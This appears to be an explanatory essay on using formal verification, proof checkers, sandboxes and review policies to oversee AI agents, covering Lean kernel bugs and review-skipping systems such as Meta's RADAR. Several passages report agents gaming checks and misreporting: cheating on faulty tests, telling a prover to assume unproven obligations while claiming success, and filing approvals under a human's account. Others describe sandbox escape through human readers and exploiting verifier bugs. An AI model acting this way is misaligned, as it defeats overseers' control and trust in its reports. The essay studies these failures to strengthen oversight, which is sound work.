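Maji also tried the 144 agreed specifications on deliberately faulty variants, and 142 passed. One of the two failures was the program that had called the first model's condition, and the other was a specification that nobody could satisfy. In an earlier version of the study, both models received the same list of facts already extracted from the text. They agreed on 50 of 52 descriptions at the first attempt, and the specifications rejected every faulty variant. If the list had contained a wrong age limit,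 neither the models' agreement nor the faulty variants would have revealed it, because a specification can reject broken programs and still enforce the wrong requirement.

Both models may misread a sentence in the same way, so their agreement doesn't show that either is right, and Maji had no expert answers to compare with. Disagreement is more informative because the overseer can use it to choose which statements a person should read.

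Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes using Claude to formalise about 30 pages of arguments about a new cryptographic system. Claude never seemed to take shortcuts. It added no hidden assumptions, and when a mistake in a formal statement made the theorem too weak, it still proved the stronger version from the paper.

Claude's formal statements contained errors that were easy to miss. It repeatedly confused the order of "for every" and "there is". For a train, "for every passenger there is a seat" is a reasonable requirement, but "there is a seat that every passenger has" puts them all in the same seat. Claude also defined attackers who knew less than real ones would, which made the system look safer than it was. Dalal's team spent most of its time revising the statements, over dozens of rounds. It found most of these errors only after building a page that showed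 each formal statement beside the English one. Dalal recommends that people write the definitions and theorem statements by hand and use the model only for the proofs.

### When a check becomes a training reward

Developers use checks to train models as well as to decide which outputs to accept. Training makes whatever behaviour passes the check more likely. A gap in the specification then does more damage, because the model can learn to exploit it.

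Suppose a model solves a certain kind of hard problem properly in 1% of attempts and passes through a gap in the specification in 2%. If the check only filters outputs, two bad results get through in every hundred attempts. If developers train the model on the accepted outputs, two thirds of the examples teach it to use the gap. In general, with a proportion *h* of honest successes and *c* of false ones, the share of bad examples is

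*c* / (*h* + *c*).

On easy tasks, where *h* might be 50%, the same 2% would make up only about 4% of the examples. The problem is therefore worst on hard tasks, where a weak overseer most needs the check.

Di and colleagues had a model write programs with proofs, used Verus to select the ones that passed, and trained the next model on them. This produced 6.9 million verified programs. The researchers had to filter out cheating proofs at each stage, and warn that otherwise the model would cheat "more and more".

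Training against a grader may also teach models, more generally, to do what the grader rewards even when it conflicts with what their developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tests for this effect, which is hard to measure because graders usually reward what developers want. If a grader rewards good code, a model trying to write good code and a model trying to get a high score will both write it.

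To separate the two motives, the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader by training two copies of it on different invented documents. One set said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other said that the grader rewarded honesty and that the leadership preferred finishing the task. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

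The test used copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. A late copy broke its promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier copy, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the effect of this belief grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

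On a set of 14 coding evaluations, the later copies also tended to follow the grader's supposed preferences more, even on trivial matters such as the choice of quotation marks. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 points in the ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and 86 in a version trained to cheat on tests.

These copies of o3 were intermediate versions without safety training, so the numbers shouldn't be taken to describe the models people use. They still suggest that training on a score can make a model more sensitive to what earns the score. Such a model would do good work under a specification that captured everything the overseer cared about, but would have little reason to do more than a weaker one required. Models can also recognise some tests as tests and behave better during them, so good conduct in an evaluation may not carry over to ordinary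 work.

Hiding some checks from the model is a partial defence. Bursuc and colleagues designed unit tests for some of the tasks they assembled, as an extra check on finished programs. They withheld these tests from the models because a model that can see the tests can easily write a program to fit them. But if developers repeatedly select models that pass the hidden tests, those tests gradually become another target.

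### Cheating when a test is wrong

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured how often agents cheat when a check is faulty. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would fail it. An agent cheated if it wrote code to satisfy the faulty test, which the instructions forbade, instead of submitting correct code or reporting the test. The rates may not apply to agents working with a proof checker, because the experiments used programming tasks graded by tests.

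Agents running on GPT-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of what each member had submitted and whether it was accepted. In the first round, 133 of 408 agents (33%) cheated. They could not have learned to cheat from their teammates, because the record was still empty.

Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents received the same sentence and an empty record, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated. The rule against cheating still applied, and the sentence only told the agents how acceptance worked.

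From the second round on, agents could also see which of their teammates' submissions had been accepted. An overseer who lets agents share work like this should not treat their failures as independent, because if one agent finds a gap in a check, the others can copy its approach.

The faulty test in these experiments rejected correct code, so it was incomplete as well as unsound. Incompleteness normally wastes only time, but if the agent can't pass honestly, every further attempt is another chance to pass some other way. An overseer can reduce this risk by limiting the number of attempts and giving agents a way to report that a check seems wrong. Someone then has to review the reports, since agents can be mistaken too, like the one that declared a true property of the election protocol false.

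## Harm outside what a check covers

Even a well-chosen specification gives no protection if the checker accepts a false proof. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which holds that you always reach 1 from any positive whole number if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. The disproof was invalid, but the proof checker Lean accepted it because of a bug in its kernel, the small program that checks every proof.

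De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the bug to how Lean's kernel checked some user-defined data types. One type's definition can use another, as when each branch of a tree holds a list of smaller trees, and the kernel builds a helper type to process such a definition. If the data never used one of the definition's parameters, that parameter dropped out of the helper type and the kernel never checked it. Someone could put a meaningless expression there and use it to prove a contradiction, from which every statement follows.

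Ordinary users were unlikely to run into this bug, because another part of Lean checks definitions before the kernel sees them. But a program inside a proof file can send a definition straight to the kernel. According to Lean's release notes (2026), the bug even worked against comparator, the recommended tool for checking proofs that may have been written to deceive. An agent that knew about the bug could have "proved" any obligation, including one stating that it may send the family's passport to a stranger.

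Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later and released a corrected version the same day.

### Using a second checker

One precaution is to run two independently written checkers and accept a proof only if both accept it. Kumar's disproof passed both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of a second checker, nanoda. Nanoda inspected the expression that the kernel skipped, but an unrelated bug in that version made it accept the expression. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its developer had carried over that part of the kernel's design.

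Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knows of no case where an independent checker caught a false proof that the main kernel had accepted. Paulson would prefer a small kernel and criticizes designs like Lean's for putting too much into the kernel. De Moura replies that the second checker still helped, because the disproof needed two different bugs, but that users must keep both checkers up to date.

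De Moura is probably right about accidental errors. If each of two checkers wrongly accepts one false proof in a thousand, and their faults are unrelated, both will accept about one in a million. But these odds don't apply to an agent that searches for a false proof that both will accept. Lean's later release notes describe another kernel bug that let through a false proof, which nanoda also accepted.

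AI models are good at this kind of search. Patrick Hulin found a different kernel bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean (2026) fixed it six days before the Collatz one. But Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* not yet having seen an agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

### A checker with its own proof

The longer-term fix is to prove the checker itself sound. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) describes con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's close supervision. Here "consistent" means that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. A contradiction has no model, so con-leche can't accept a proof of one unless set theory is contradictory.

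This protection requires very little computation. Con-leche can check Lean's entire main library of mathematics in about 100 seconds on eight threads, using 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel. In November, people used it to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

The consistency proof still relies on trusted software. The official Lean kernel checked it, and the compiler that turns con-leche into a runnable program could have bugs. To reduce the risk from the compiler, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. A false proof that got past both versions would probably have to exploit faults in two unrelated compilers or in the software that runs their programs.

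Other faults lie outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean marking a nonsensical proof as correct because a low-level function that extracts part of a string is faulty. A discussion of *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes two bugs in a verified program. One let an attacker stop the program from working, which the specification didn't rule out. The other was a memory error in the C++ software that runs Lean programs, which the proofs assumed was correct.

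Max von Hippel, a formal-methods researcher, therefore calls for verifiers and sandboxes that can withstand a deliberate attack. Von Hippel's *The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* lists possible weak points of a verifier, including contradictory axioms, imported definitions that don't mean what users assume, and tampering with the software the verifier depends on. Von Hippel and a colleague, Quinn Dougherty, have begun fuzzing Lean to look for proofs of contradictions. Von Hippel also suggests holding contests in which people or agents try to break out of sandboxes, then fixing whatever they exploited.

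Such contests can find faults but can't show that none remain. The overseer also has to trust the hardware, because every proof about a program assumes that the processor carries out its instructions correctly.

### From a correct record to a safe world

Even a sound checker applies the family's 2,000-euro limit to the amount in the Airlock's record, which may differ from the amount that leaves the family's account. If the Airlock recorded payments only when receipts arrived, the agent could spend the same money twice before then, while the record still showed a total within the budget.

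Ciliberto and colleagues avoid this by recording each payment's limit before asking the payment provider to issue it. For payment *j*, let *r*ⱼ be the limit in the record, *u*ⱼ the limit that the provider issued and *a*ⱼ the amount it has charged. The record is a safe description of the account if, for every *j*,

*a*ⱼ ≤ *u*ⱼ ≤ *r*ⱼ.

Adding up the payments shows that the total charged is at most the total recorded, which the contract caps at 2,000 euros. The family therefore can't be charged more than that, even if some charges arrive after the contract ends.

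For *u*ⱼ ≤ *r*ⱼ to hold, the Airlock's payment routine must record each payment before issuing it, never delete an entry, and be the only thing that can issue payments. A programmer can prove that the routine behaves this way. But *a*ⱼ ≤ *u*ⱼ depends on the provider, whose system the family didn't build and can't inspect. If the provider lets charges exceed the limit by 5%, the routine has to record the limit plus 5%.

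What a record is supposed to mean also matters. A digital signature can show that a booking service sent a confirmation, but not that the hotel will honor it. If the hotel later cancels, it is still true that the service confirmed the rooms, but the family no longer has them. If the agency is to be paid only when the family has its rooms, someone must take responsibility for whether the hotel honors the booking.

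Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that the parties record before signing who answers for each assumption. For the travel contract, the list might include:

| Assumption | Who answers for it | Possible support |
|---|---|---|
| The routine records each payment before sending it | Developer of the payment routine | A proof about the code |
| Charges stay within the issued limits | Payment provider | A commitment, and checks against its statements |
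| Confirmed rooms remain available until the confirmation expires | Booking service and hotel | A commitment to hold the room |
| The agent can act only through the Airlock | Operator of the Airlock | Inspection of the sandbox and its permissions |
| The clauses protect what the parties care about | The family and the agency | Examples of bad outcomes that the clauses would allow |

The parties may also accept a risk they can't remove. A provider's promise to refund excess charges is useful, but it is not evidence that the provider will respect the limits. And a refund can't undo some harms, such as the disclosure of a passport.

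### DNA synthesis and provable safety

Some researchers want proofs to prevent much larger harms. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that proof is the only way to guarantee control of very capable AI. Their main reason is that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false statement. One proof checker they mention is only 300 lines of Python.

One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA. To stop terrorists from using AI to create a deadly virus, the machine would refuse to operate without a proof of safety. The proof obligation might be

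for every sequence *d* that the machine makes and every use *w* of it, not Harm(*d*, *w*).

Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* uses DNA as an example of how a demand for proof can move a problem without solving it. To prove that DNA is harmless, someone would have to define harm and supply a mathematical model of what DNA does in living things. The difficulty would then be showing that the model matches reality. Biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, and Hatfield-Dodds describes the proposal as asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Hatfield-Dodds would prefer researchers to work directly on which threats are plausible and what would stop them.

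Even a perfect theory of biology would not be enough to prove safety, because the effect of a virus depends on the person it infects, and nobody can measure a human body in the detail required. An inspector would also have to confirm that the machine in the laboratory matches the one in the proof, with no faulty parts or hidden changes.

Tegmark and Omohundro were right to expect rapid progress in finding proofs. In 2023 they thought the two hardest steps were writing the code and proving it correct, and Claude has since done much of this work for 123 software libraries. But the objections to the DNA example still seem decisive, because a better prover doesn't provide a model of biology, and nobody has written down the statement it would have to prove.

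A DNA machine could still use a narrower check, such as refusing any order that matches a sequence on a list of known dangerous ones. A program can test this without a model of the human body. The check would be worth having, but it would not detect a dangerous sequence that nobody had listed.

### Which objections apply to software

The objection about models of the world is much weaker for a property such as new(*f*) = old(*f*). The rules of the programming language determine what both versions do, and the checker can read their complete text, so it doesn't need a model of passengers or trains. Claude's library proofs do rely on a mathematical model of Linux and a processor, which is part of the trusted base, but engineers designed those systems to follow written rules.

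The objection applies again when a property mentions anything outside the program. The property "the function never returns a fare above 200 pounds" concerns only the code, but "no passenger ever pays more than 200 pounds" also depends on the bank, the card reader and the staff at the ticket office.

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that neural networks are far too large for formal verification. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to prove that a model is safe, but not for an overseer who checks only its output. A narrow check also doesn't require a definition of harm. The check "This command deletes nothing outside the build folder" is precise because it doesn't cover whether deleting the build folder is a good idea.

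Software has a similar problem to that of matching a proof to a physical machine, because a server may run a different version from the one somebody verified. An overseer who checks the code and runs it on their own computer can largely avoid this. If another company operates the Airlock, the parties can use remote attestation, in which the hardware provides signed evidence of which software is running.

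Hatfield-Dodds also points out that a tool that only gives advice becomes part of an agent as soon as somebody writes a short loop that queries it and carries out its advice. A proof about the tool alone doesn't cover what that larger system does.

### Actions that never reach the checker

A checker can't stop an action it never receives. If the family's agent can use the Airlock but also has the bank account password, it can pay a hotel directly without proving anything.

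Ciliberto and colleagues examine how such a payment would affect the guarantee. If the payment doesn't appear in the Airlock's record, the record no longer describes the account. If it changes the record in a way that the tool models omit, proofs based on those models no longer apply. The designers could expand the models to include everything the agent might do directly. But then every call might coincide with a forbidden payment, so the agent could never prove that a call was safe, and the Airlock would reject all its requests.

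The usual solution is complete mediation, a long-standing principle of computer security that requires every action on a protected resource to pass through the check. The overseer isolates the agent and every program it starts, so that they can reach the resource only through the checker. The agent doesn't hold the passwords, can't alter the checker's files, and can't change a request after the checker has approved it.

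Isolation can be stricter than necessary, since an agent can safely keep direct access to a service if nothing it could do there would break the contract. But isolation restricts only the agent, so a relative who knows the bank password could still overspend.

An agent can also escape its sandbox through the people who use its output. Von Hippel warns that if you don't know how a misaligned AI system would escape, it will probably escape through you. Code can satisfy every formal property and still contain a comment that persuades an engineer to run something outside the sandbox. The overseer can reduce this risk by acting on the checker's result without reading the agent's explanation, but some risk remains because somebody will eventually use the work.

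### Harmless tools in combination

Suppose the railway gives its agent two tools. One edits files in a folder of newsletter templates, and its checker confirms that the agent changes nothing outside that folder. The other sends the current newsletter to customers, and its checker confirms that the recipients have subscribed. Each check works correctly, but together the tools let the agent send any message to every subscriber.

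Von Hippel compares this to what security researchers call a weird machine. A program meant only to read data may have so many features that a carefully designed file can make it carry out computations its developers never intended. Similarly, ordinary tools for reading files and fetching web pages may together let an agent run arbitrary programs or communicate secretly with other agents. Von Hippel wants a theory for identifying when a set of permissions allows this. No program can decide this in every case, but better proof tools might settle many cases.

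An invariant on the whole state, like the family's limit on total spending, prevents harmful combinations if it covers the harm. For the newsletter, the railway could require that customers receive only text a person has approved. The agent could still edit the templates, but the checker would block the newsletter until somebody approved the new text.

Such a rule works only for harms somebody has anticipated. The railway would have to realise that the two tools could be used together before it could write the rule. Giving the agent fewer tools is a cruder precaution, but it also reduces the number of combinations nobody has thought of.

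### Deployment failures as error terms

Most guarantees list their practical assumptions separately from the mathematics. Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, include some of them in the guarantee as error terms. Their system divides an agent's work among four components:

- The planner, which is the agent, proposes an action.
- The gateway allows or denies it and signs the decision.
- The effector carries out allowed actions, and is the only component with the credentials to do so.
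- The recorder adds each step to a signed record that nobody can alter without leaving evidence.

A validator then checks the record. Among other things, it confirms that the gateway allowed every recorded effect, that no effect followed a denial, and that the chain of entries is unbroken. It issues a certificate only if every check passes.

The main theorem limits the probability that an attacker can produce a record that passes these tests although the system has broken one of its guarantees:

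P(false certificate) ≤ δ + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock.

The first term, δ, covers forged signatures and other failures of the cryptography, and is negligible in a well-designed system. The others are the probabilities of failures in the way an organisation runs the system:

- **ε_tc (trace completeness):** an action took effect without appearing in the record.
- **ε_dep (dependencies):** a step used information that the record doesn't list, so repeating the step may give a different result.
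- **ε_clock (clock):** the recorder's times are out of order, so an expired permission might look valid.

Suppose δ is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, ε_tc is one in a thousand and the other two are each one in ten thousand. The limit is then about 0.12%, and almost all of it comes from ε_tc. Stronger cryptography would make no noticeable difference. Halving ε_tc, the chance of an unrecorded action, would lower the limit to 0.07%.

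Rhodes and Kang show how to make ε_tc small. They prove that every change within the system's declared boundary appears in the record if three conditions hold: only the effector can change anything, it must wait for the recorder's signed acknowledgement before each change, and nobody has stolen the recorder's key. A leaked password breaks the first condition, because someone could then make changes without the effector. Controlling who holds the credentials is therefore a practical priority for the overseer.

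An overseer shouldn't put too much confidence in a particular number from the formula. Rhodes and Kang don't estimate its three terms, and a failure rate measured in ordinary use may be a poor guide to the rate with a hostile agent, because an agent that finds one unrecorded route can use it every time. The theorem also assumes that nobody has stolen the gateway's or recorder's signing keys, and it has no error term for key theft.

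In tests of a prototype, the validator rejected every record that the researchers had altered or that contained an unauthorised action, across 10,000 trials of each type of attack. The system added about 2.7 milliseconds per task. But the validator reads only the record, so it can't detect an action that is missing from it. The overseer needs an independent source to find missing actions. For example, the railway could compare its bank statements with the agent's record each day, and any payment that appears only on a statement would show that payments can bypass the gateway.

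## Deciding which outputs can skip human review

A check can take the place of a human reader if five conditions hold:

1. The overseer understands the property.
2. No output with the property can do the harm that matters.
3. The check is sound.
4. The agent can't alter the check.
5. Every output of that kind has to pass the check before it takes effect.

Let *A*(*o*) mean that the check accepts output *o*, *P*(*o*) that *o* has the property, and Harm(*o*) that *o* would do the harm the overseer wants to prevent. Soundness means *A*(*o*) ⇒ *P*(*o*). If the property also rules out the harm, then *P*(*o*) ⇒ not Harm(*o*), and together these give

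*A*(*o*) ⇒ not Harm(*o*).

If only accepted outputs take effect, none of them does that harm.

A checker's soundness can be proved, as con-leche's has been. But a person has to judge whether the property rules out the harm, because that depends on what the overseer cares about. They can judge this only if they understand the property. The check doesn't have to be complete, because an incomplete check normally just sends more outputs to a human reader.

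Agents do interfere with weak checks. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes using agents to write security software with machine-checked proofs. Early on, when the agent couldn't prove some of its proof obligations, it set the prover to assume them and reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent began marking code as exempt from proof. Some code legitimately needs that exemption, so Philipp still relies on a person to catch its misuse.

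The rules for skipping review need the same protection. According to Stark, the software company Ona requires its head of product design and engineering to approve any change to the criteria or to the reviewing agent's prompt, and it treats replacing the AI model as a policy change.

An agent that uses a person's login can also bypass a rule requiring human approval. At the start-up Bashi AI, 71 of the 263 merges that needed a second person's approval had only approvals that an agent had filed under the technical lead's account. Separate accounts for agents would have prevented this. The figures come from Pipeline Mag's *Agent Approvals Logged as the Tech Lead's* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the lead's own audit.

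### A rename, a migration, a new feature and a research conclusion

Suppose the railway's agent asks to rename `fare` to `base_fare`, and the overseer carries out the request with a trusted refactoring tool. The property is that the program behaves as before, which is easy to understand and rules out nearly all the harm a rename could do. The agent submits only the request, so it can't tamper with the tool. The main exception is a program that looks up its own parts by name. The overseer should send renames in such programs to a person, but other renames can skip review.

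A database migration changes how a database organises its records. Say the agent splits each passenger's name into two columns, one for the first name and one for the surname. A trial run on a copy can test whether any data would be lost by putting the two parts back together:

for every row *r*, join(first(*r*), last(*r*)) = name(*r*).

This is a good check for missing data, but a migration can do harm in other ways. It might give "Mary Ann Smith" the surname "Ann Smith" and still pass. Another program may still need the old column, or the migration may lock the table for an hour while passengers try to buy tickets. The check saves a reviewer from looking for lost names, but a person should still read the migration.

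A new feature, such as a group discount, has no older version to compare it with. The overseer can require that fares for single passengers stay the same and that no fare is negative, and can restrict which resources the code uses. These checks limit the damage, but they don't confirm that a family of four pays the right price, which would require someone to formalise the discount policy. Some requirements are hard to formalise at all. Philipp, whose agents also built a messaging program, notes that no proof obligation expresses whether its interface is smooth or visually acceptable.

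A research conclusion is the hardest of the four to check. If an agent reports that late trains cause passengers to cancel their season tickets, a program can rerun the analysis and confirm that the figures come from the real sales records. It can't confirm that the delays, rather than a fare rise in the same month, caused the cancellations. The railway might then spend millions on the wrong problem. Von Hippel considers this a serious risk of autonomous AI research, because influential findings can change what society does even if the agent has no other way to act. Mathematics is an exception, since a proof checker can confirm the whole conclusion, and people need to read only the theorem's statement and definitions.

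### Scalable formal oversight

Some researchers want to machine-check as much of AI systems' work as possible, an approach Mike Dodds and Evan Miyazono named scalable formal oversight. It includes requiring agents to prove that their programs are secure and using formal rules to monitor what agents do.

*The Scalable Formal Oversight Research Program* presents von Hippel's case for formally checking AI output. AI models are becoming more capable, and aligning them with what people want may prove impossible. People will still want to use them, so they will need a way to audit work from a system they can't trust. A formal check doesn't depend on the model's motives, so von Hippel describes the approach as "about the box, not the monster you put in it". Von Hippel also expects AI to make proofs easy enough to produce for this to be practical.

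Von Hippel concedes that the output may do harm that nobody specified, or that nobody could specify formally, such as text that is psychologically harmful to read. The agent may also attack the verifier, and the approach may be of little use for work other than programming. In *Proofs, Not Prayers*, von Hippel adds that the approach won't stop a model from teaching someone to make a chemical weapon, or a company from using correct software for something profitable but dangerous to society, such as large-scale gambling on house prices. It also costs more than having no safety system, so somebody has to persuade companies to adopt it.

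Most importantly, Von Hippel concedes that writing specifications is "exceedingly difficult, even for experts", and doubts that the programme can succeed without much better tools for it.

A reader of the post also asked whether this research might make misaligned agents better programmers. Von Hippel shares the concern but expects AI to surpass people at software engineering soon anyway, and would rather have some formal means of control by then. This is a reasonable bet if the work goes mainly into checkers and specifications. The case is weaker for training models to write secure programs, another project on his list.

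### Reading the specification instead of the code

Another reader argued, and Von Hippel agreed, that better specification tools would only move the problem. A machine can check whether a program meets its formal specification, but not whether the specification describes what people need.

This went wrong in Philipp's project, where the agent swapped two values in the formula for the encryption keys while writing a program for secure remote connections. All 1,190 of the program's proof obligations succeeded because none covered the order of the values. The program could even begin a connection with OpenSSH, a widely used independent program, but the first encrypted message failed.

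The usual reply is that a specification is much easier to review than the code. Kleppmann argues that writing a specification is far quicker than writing a proof by hand. Hickey (2026), in *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents*, compares reading a 25-line specification with 5,000 lines of agent-written code. Hickey proposes that engineers stop reading code changes and estimates that this would save more than 90% of their attention, though nobody has measured the saving. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) suggests keeping a specification under 1,500 words, or 15 minutes of reading.

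Expert readers can find mistakes that proofs miss. In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026), a case study in online banking, reviewers focused on the specification and never inspected the code line by line. For *AuXSpec* (2026), a researcher with Lean experience read 300 formal specification problems. Fourteen had errors in their specifications, and nine of those were caught only by reading. In those nine cases, someone had already correctly proved that a runnable version of the specification agreed with the formal one, but both versions were wrong.

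The reply fails if the overseer can't understand the specification, however short it is. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested this with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each person saw 30 formal specifications for a team's movements in a game of capture the flag and had to say whether each one guaranteed a win, allowed a loss, or couldn't be satisfied by any plan.

People answered correctly 45% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. They did worst in the most important cases, where a specification allowed the team to lose, and got most of those wrong. They were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

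The specifications contained only 17 to 49 symbols, and within that range the researchers found no significant effect of length. Translating the formulas into English also made no significant difference. Familiarity with formal methods helped modestly. The participants had only a short introduction to the notation, so engineers who work with a specification every day should do better. But the study is a good reason to test whether overseers can spot a bad specification before relying on them to do so. Hickey acknowledges that readability is an open question and plans an experiment on it.

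The reply also fails if a specification is short because it leaves out what matters. The banking case study used a conservation rule, which says payments must neither create nor destroy money. The rule and its proof still worked without modification after the program gained scheduled payments, although the code had grown substantially. But the rule also allows a payment to the wrong customer, because the total stays the same. Preventing that takes more rules, and a complete specification of a bank's website could be nearly as tiring to read as the code. Once the specifications in the case study exceeded a few pages, the AI sometimes dropped whole sections without warning.

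### What each check leaves to a person

A check that compares two versions of a program needs little or no new specification, because the old version serves as the specification. For other checks, someone has to write down what is allowed, and that is often the part that takes the most work.

| Check | What acceptance establishes | Who states the property | Main cost | What is left to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
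| Comparing syntax trees or machine code | The two versions match in structure or instructions | Nobody, since the old version is the standard | Very little, but it rejects many harmless edits | Whether the old behaviour was right |
| Trusted refactoring tool | The change is an approved refactoring | The tool's developers | Thousands of lines of tool code to trust | Which refactorings to allow, and programs that inspect themselves |
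| Equivalence proof | Both versions give the same results on every permitted input | The old version sets the standard, and the overseer approves the precondition | Seconds for small functions, but it can't handle much ordinary code | The precondition, and effects such as timing |
| Differential fuzzing | No difference appeared on the inputs tried | The old version sets the standard, and the overseer approves the input generator | Often about a minute of computing | Rare inputs, and inputs an attacker chose |
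| Type and effect check | The code uses only permitted resources | Whoever writes the agent's interface | Less than a second per snippet, plus writing the interface | Wrong actions within the permissions |
| Trial run with a fixed rule | The recorded effects of this run obey the rule | The overseer | A second or two per command, plus writing the rule | Messages, payments and anything that runs later |
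| Proof supplied by the agent | The stated property holds in every case the model covers | The overseer, or the parties to a contract | Finding the proof, and writing the specification and models | Whether the statement and models are right |

Proofs cost less than they used to. Philipp spent about 16 hours on supervision and 150 euros on fees for three security modules. One module took roughly six hours of supervision, whereas a junior developer needed about six weeks for a comparable program and proof. Hickey reports a test on five small systems programs in which an agent that specified and verified its own code cost at most 2.9 times as much as one that didn't, and less than 40% more for three of the programs. These are small samples, and most of Philipp's proofs show only that the code can't fail in certain ways while running, not that it computes the right result.

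Checks on actions may be more useful than checks on code, because people who read code carefully often don't read commands. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking at it closely. In more than half of the answers about what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, developers wanted agents to be bounded, observable or reversible, which are properties that effect checks and trial runs provide.

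### How much harm gets through

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 outputs, 20 of them harmful. A tired reviewer who catches 5% of the harmful ones will stop one and let 19 through.

Suppose that a check covers 800 of the outputs, including 8 harmful ones. The check is sound, but the property it verifies doesn't rule out every kind of harm, so it misses 2 of those 8. The other 200 outputs, including 12 harmful ones, go to a reviewer who has less to read and catches 17% of the harmful ones. The two reviewers' catch rates are the late and early rates from Anthropic's tester study, but the other numbers are invented.

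| Arrangement | Outputs | Harmful | Stopped | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tired reviewer reads everything | 1,000 | 20 | 1 | 19 |
| Check covers part of the work | 800 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fresher reviewer reads the rest | 200 | 12 | 2 | 10 |

About 12 harmful outputs now get through instead of 19. Most of the improvement comes from the check, but 10 of the remaining 12 are in the group it doesn't cover. A perfect check on the 800 would only reduce the total to 10, and doubling the reviewer's catch rate to 34% would help just as much.

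A catch rate of 17% may be too low for people who look closely at the work. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) gave people agent-written work with hidden defects, such as a mistake in the rules for refunds. The participants fixed 28% of the defects in the first round and 51% in the second. At a rate of 51%, about 8 harmful outputs would get through in the example. But in some cases people produced evidence of the defect themselves and still didn't recognise it.

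*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 actions, then gets steadily worse from fatigue. When the reviewer checked all 125 test actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When an imperfect automatic guard chose 64% of the actions for review, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. This result follows from the assumed fatigue, so it isn't evidence about real people, but it shows how reviewing more actions can make oversight less safe.

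The example also assumes that the agent can't influence which group an output goes into. If it can send all 20 harmful outputs to the reviewer, about 17 get through. If it knows which harms the check misses, it can make all 20 harmful outputs of those kinds and send them to the check. All 20 then get through, one more than with the tired reviewer.

The agent could also tire the reviewer out. In another of Turan's simulations, an attacker hides one malicious action among routine ones. When the guard sends 88% of the routine actions for review, the attack succeeds 40% of the time with 50 routine actions. When the guard sends 26%, the attack fails with fewer than about 100.

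An overseer should therefore sort outputs by something the agent can't fake, such as whether the trusted tool made the change, which the overseer knows because it ran the tool. A description that calls the change a refactoring isn't good enough, because the agent wrote it. Any output that doesn't clearly belong to the checked group should go to a person.

### Organisations that merge changes unread

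Many agent-written changes already skip human review. Amplifying, which tracks agents' work in public code repositories, examined 268 merged pull requests from the more established repositories in mid-2026 and found no human reviewer for 54.5%. In the survey reported by Kerner, only 14% of respondents said their organisations had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-written code.

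*Software 2.0* describes ShellSyntaxTree, a project whose owner rarely reads the code. The program splits shell commands into their parts so that an AI assistant called Netclaw can recognise commands its user has already approved. An agent once worked on ShellSyntaxTree unattended for two and a half days.

The owner works on the specification instead of reading the code, and maintains a collection of thousands of commands with their expected results. Every new version must produce the expected result for every command, which takes less than a minute to check. If a command is too complex to analyse, the program reports this instead of guessing. The owner also tries early versions in Netclaw and adds any failures to the collection.

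This is testing rather than proof, and the owner admits that new versions sometimes break things that used to work. The project also has an unusually narrow purpose. The owner says developers should still read most AI-written code, because most software handles private data and outside systems that take a lot of work to check. ShellSyntaxTree also calls for caution because it helps decide which commands skip human approval, so a mistake in its unread code could let an agent run a command that nobody has approved.

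Meta merges many more changes without human review. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe a system called RADAR that had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. It treats changes differently depending on where they come from:

- **Fixed transformations**, such as replacing an outdated function throughout the code, need approval only once. Later changes made by the same transformation skip individual review by people and AI.
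- **AI-written changes** must pass fixed rules, a model that estimates the risk of an incident, and a language model that reads the code.
- **Recurring tasks for Meta's coding agent** also need a good record over the previous 60 days, with no incidents, and have a daily limit on merges. Tasks with words such as "test" in their names are excluded, so that an agent can't change the tests without human oversight.

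Fixed transformations come closest to meeting the five conditions, because a person can study the transformation and no language model writes the changes. The paper doesn't report their results separately. Across all the changes RADAR reviewed, engineers reversed changes at a third of the rate for other changes, and the rate of serious incidents was one fiftieth as high. These figures show that low-risk changes can go through in large numbers without an obvious rise in incidents, but not that skipping review reduced the risk, because RADAR selects changes that seem safe.

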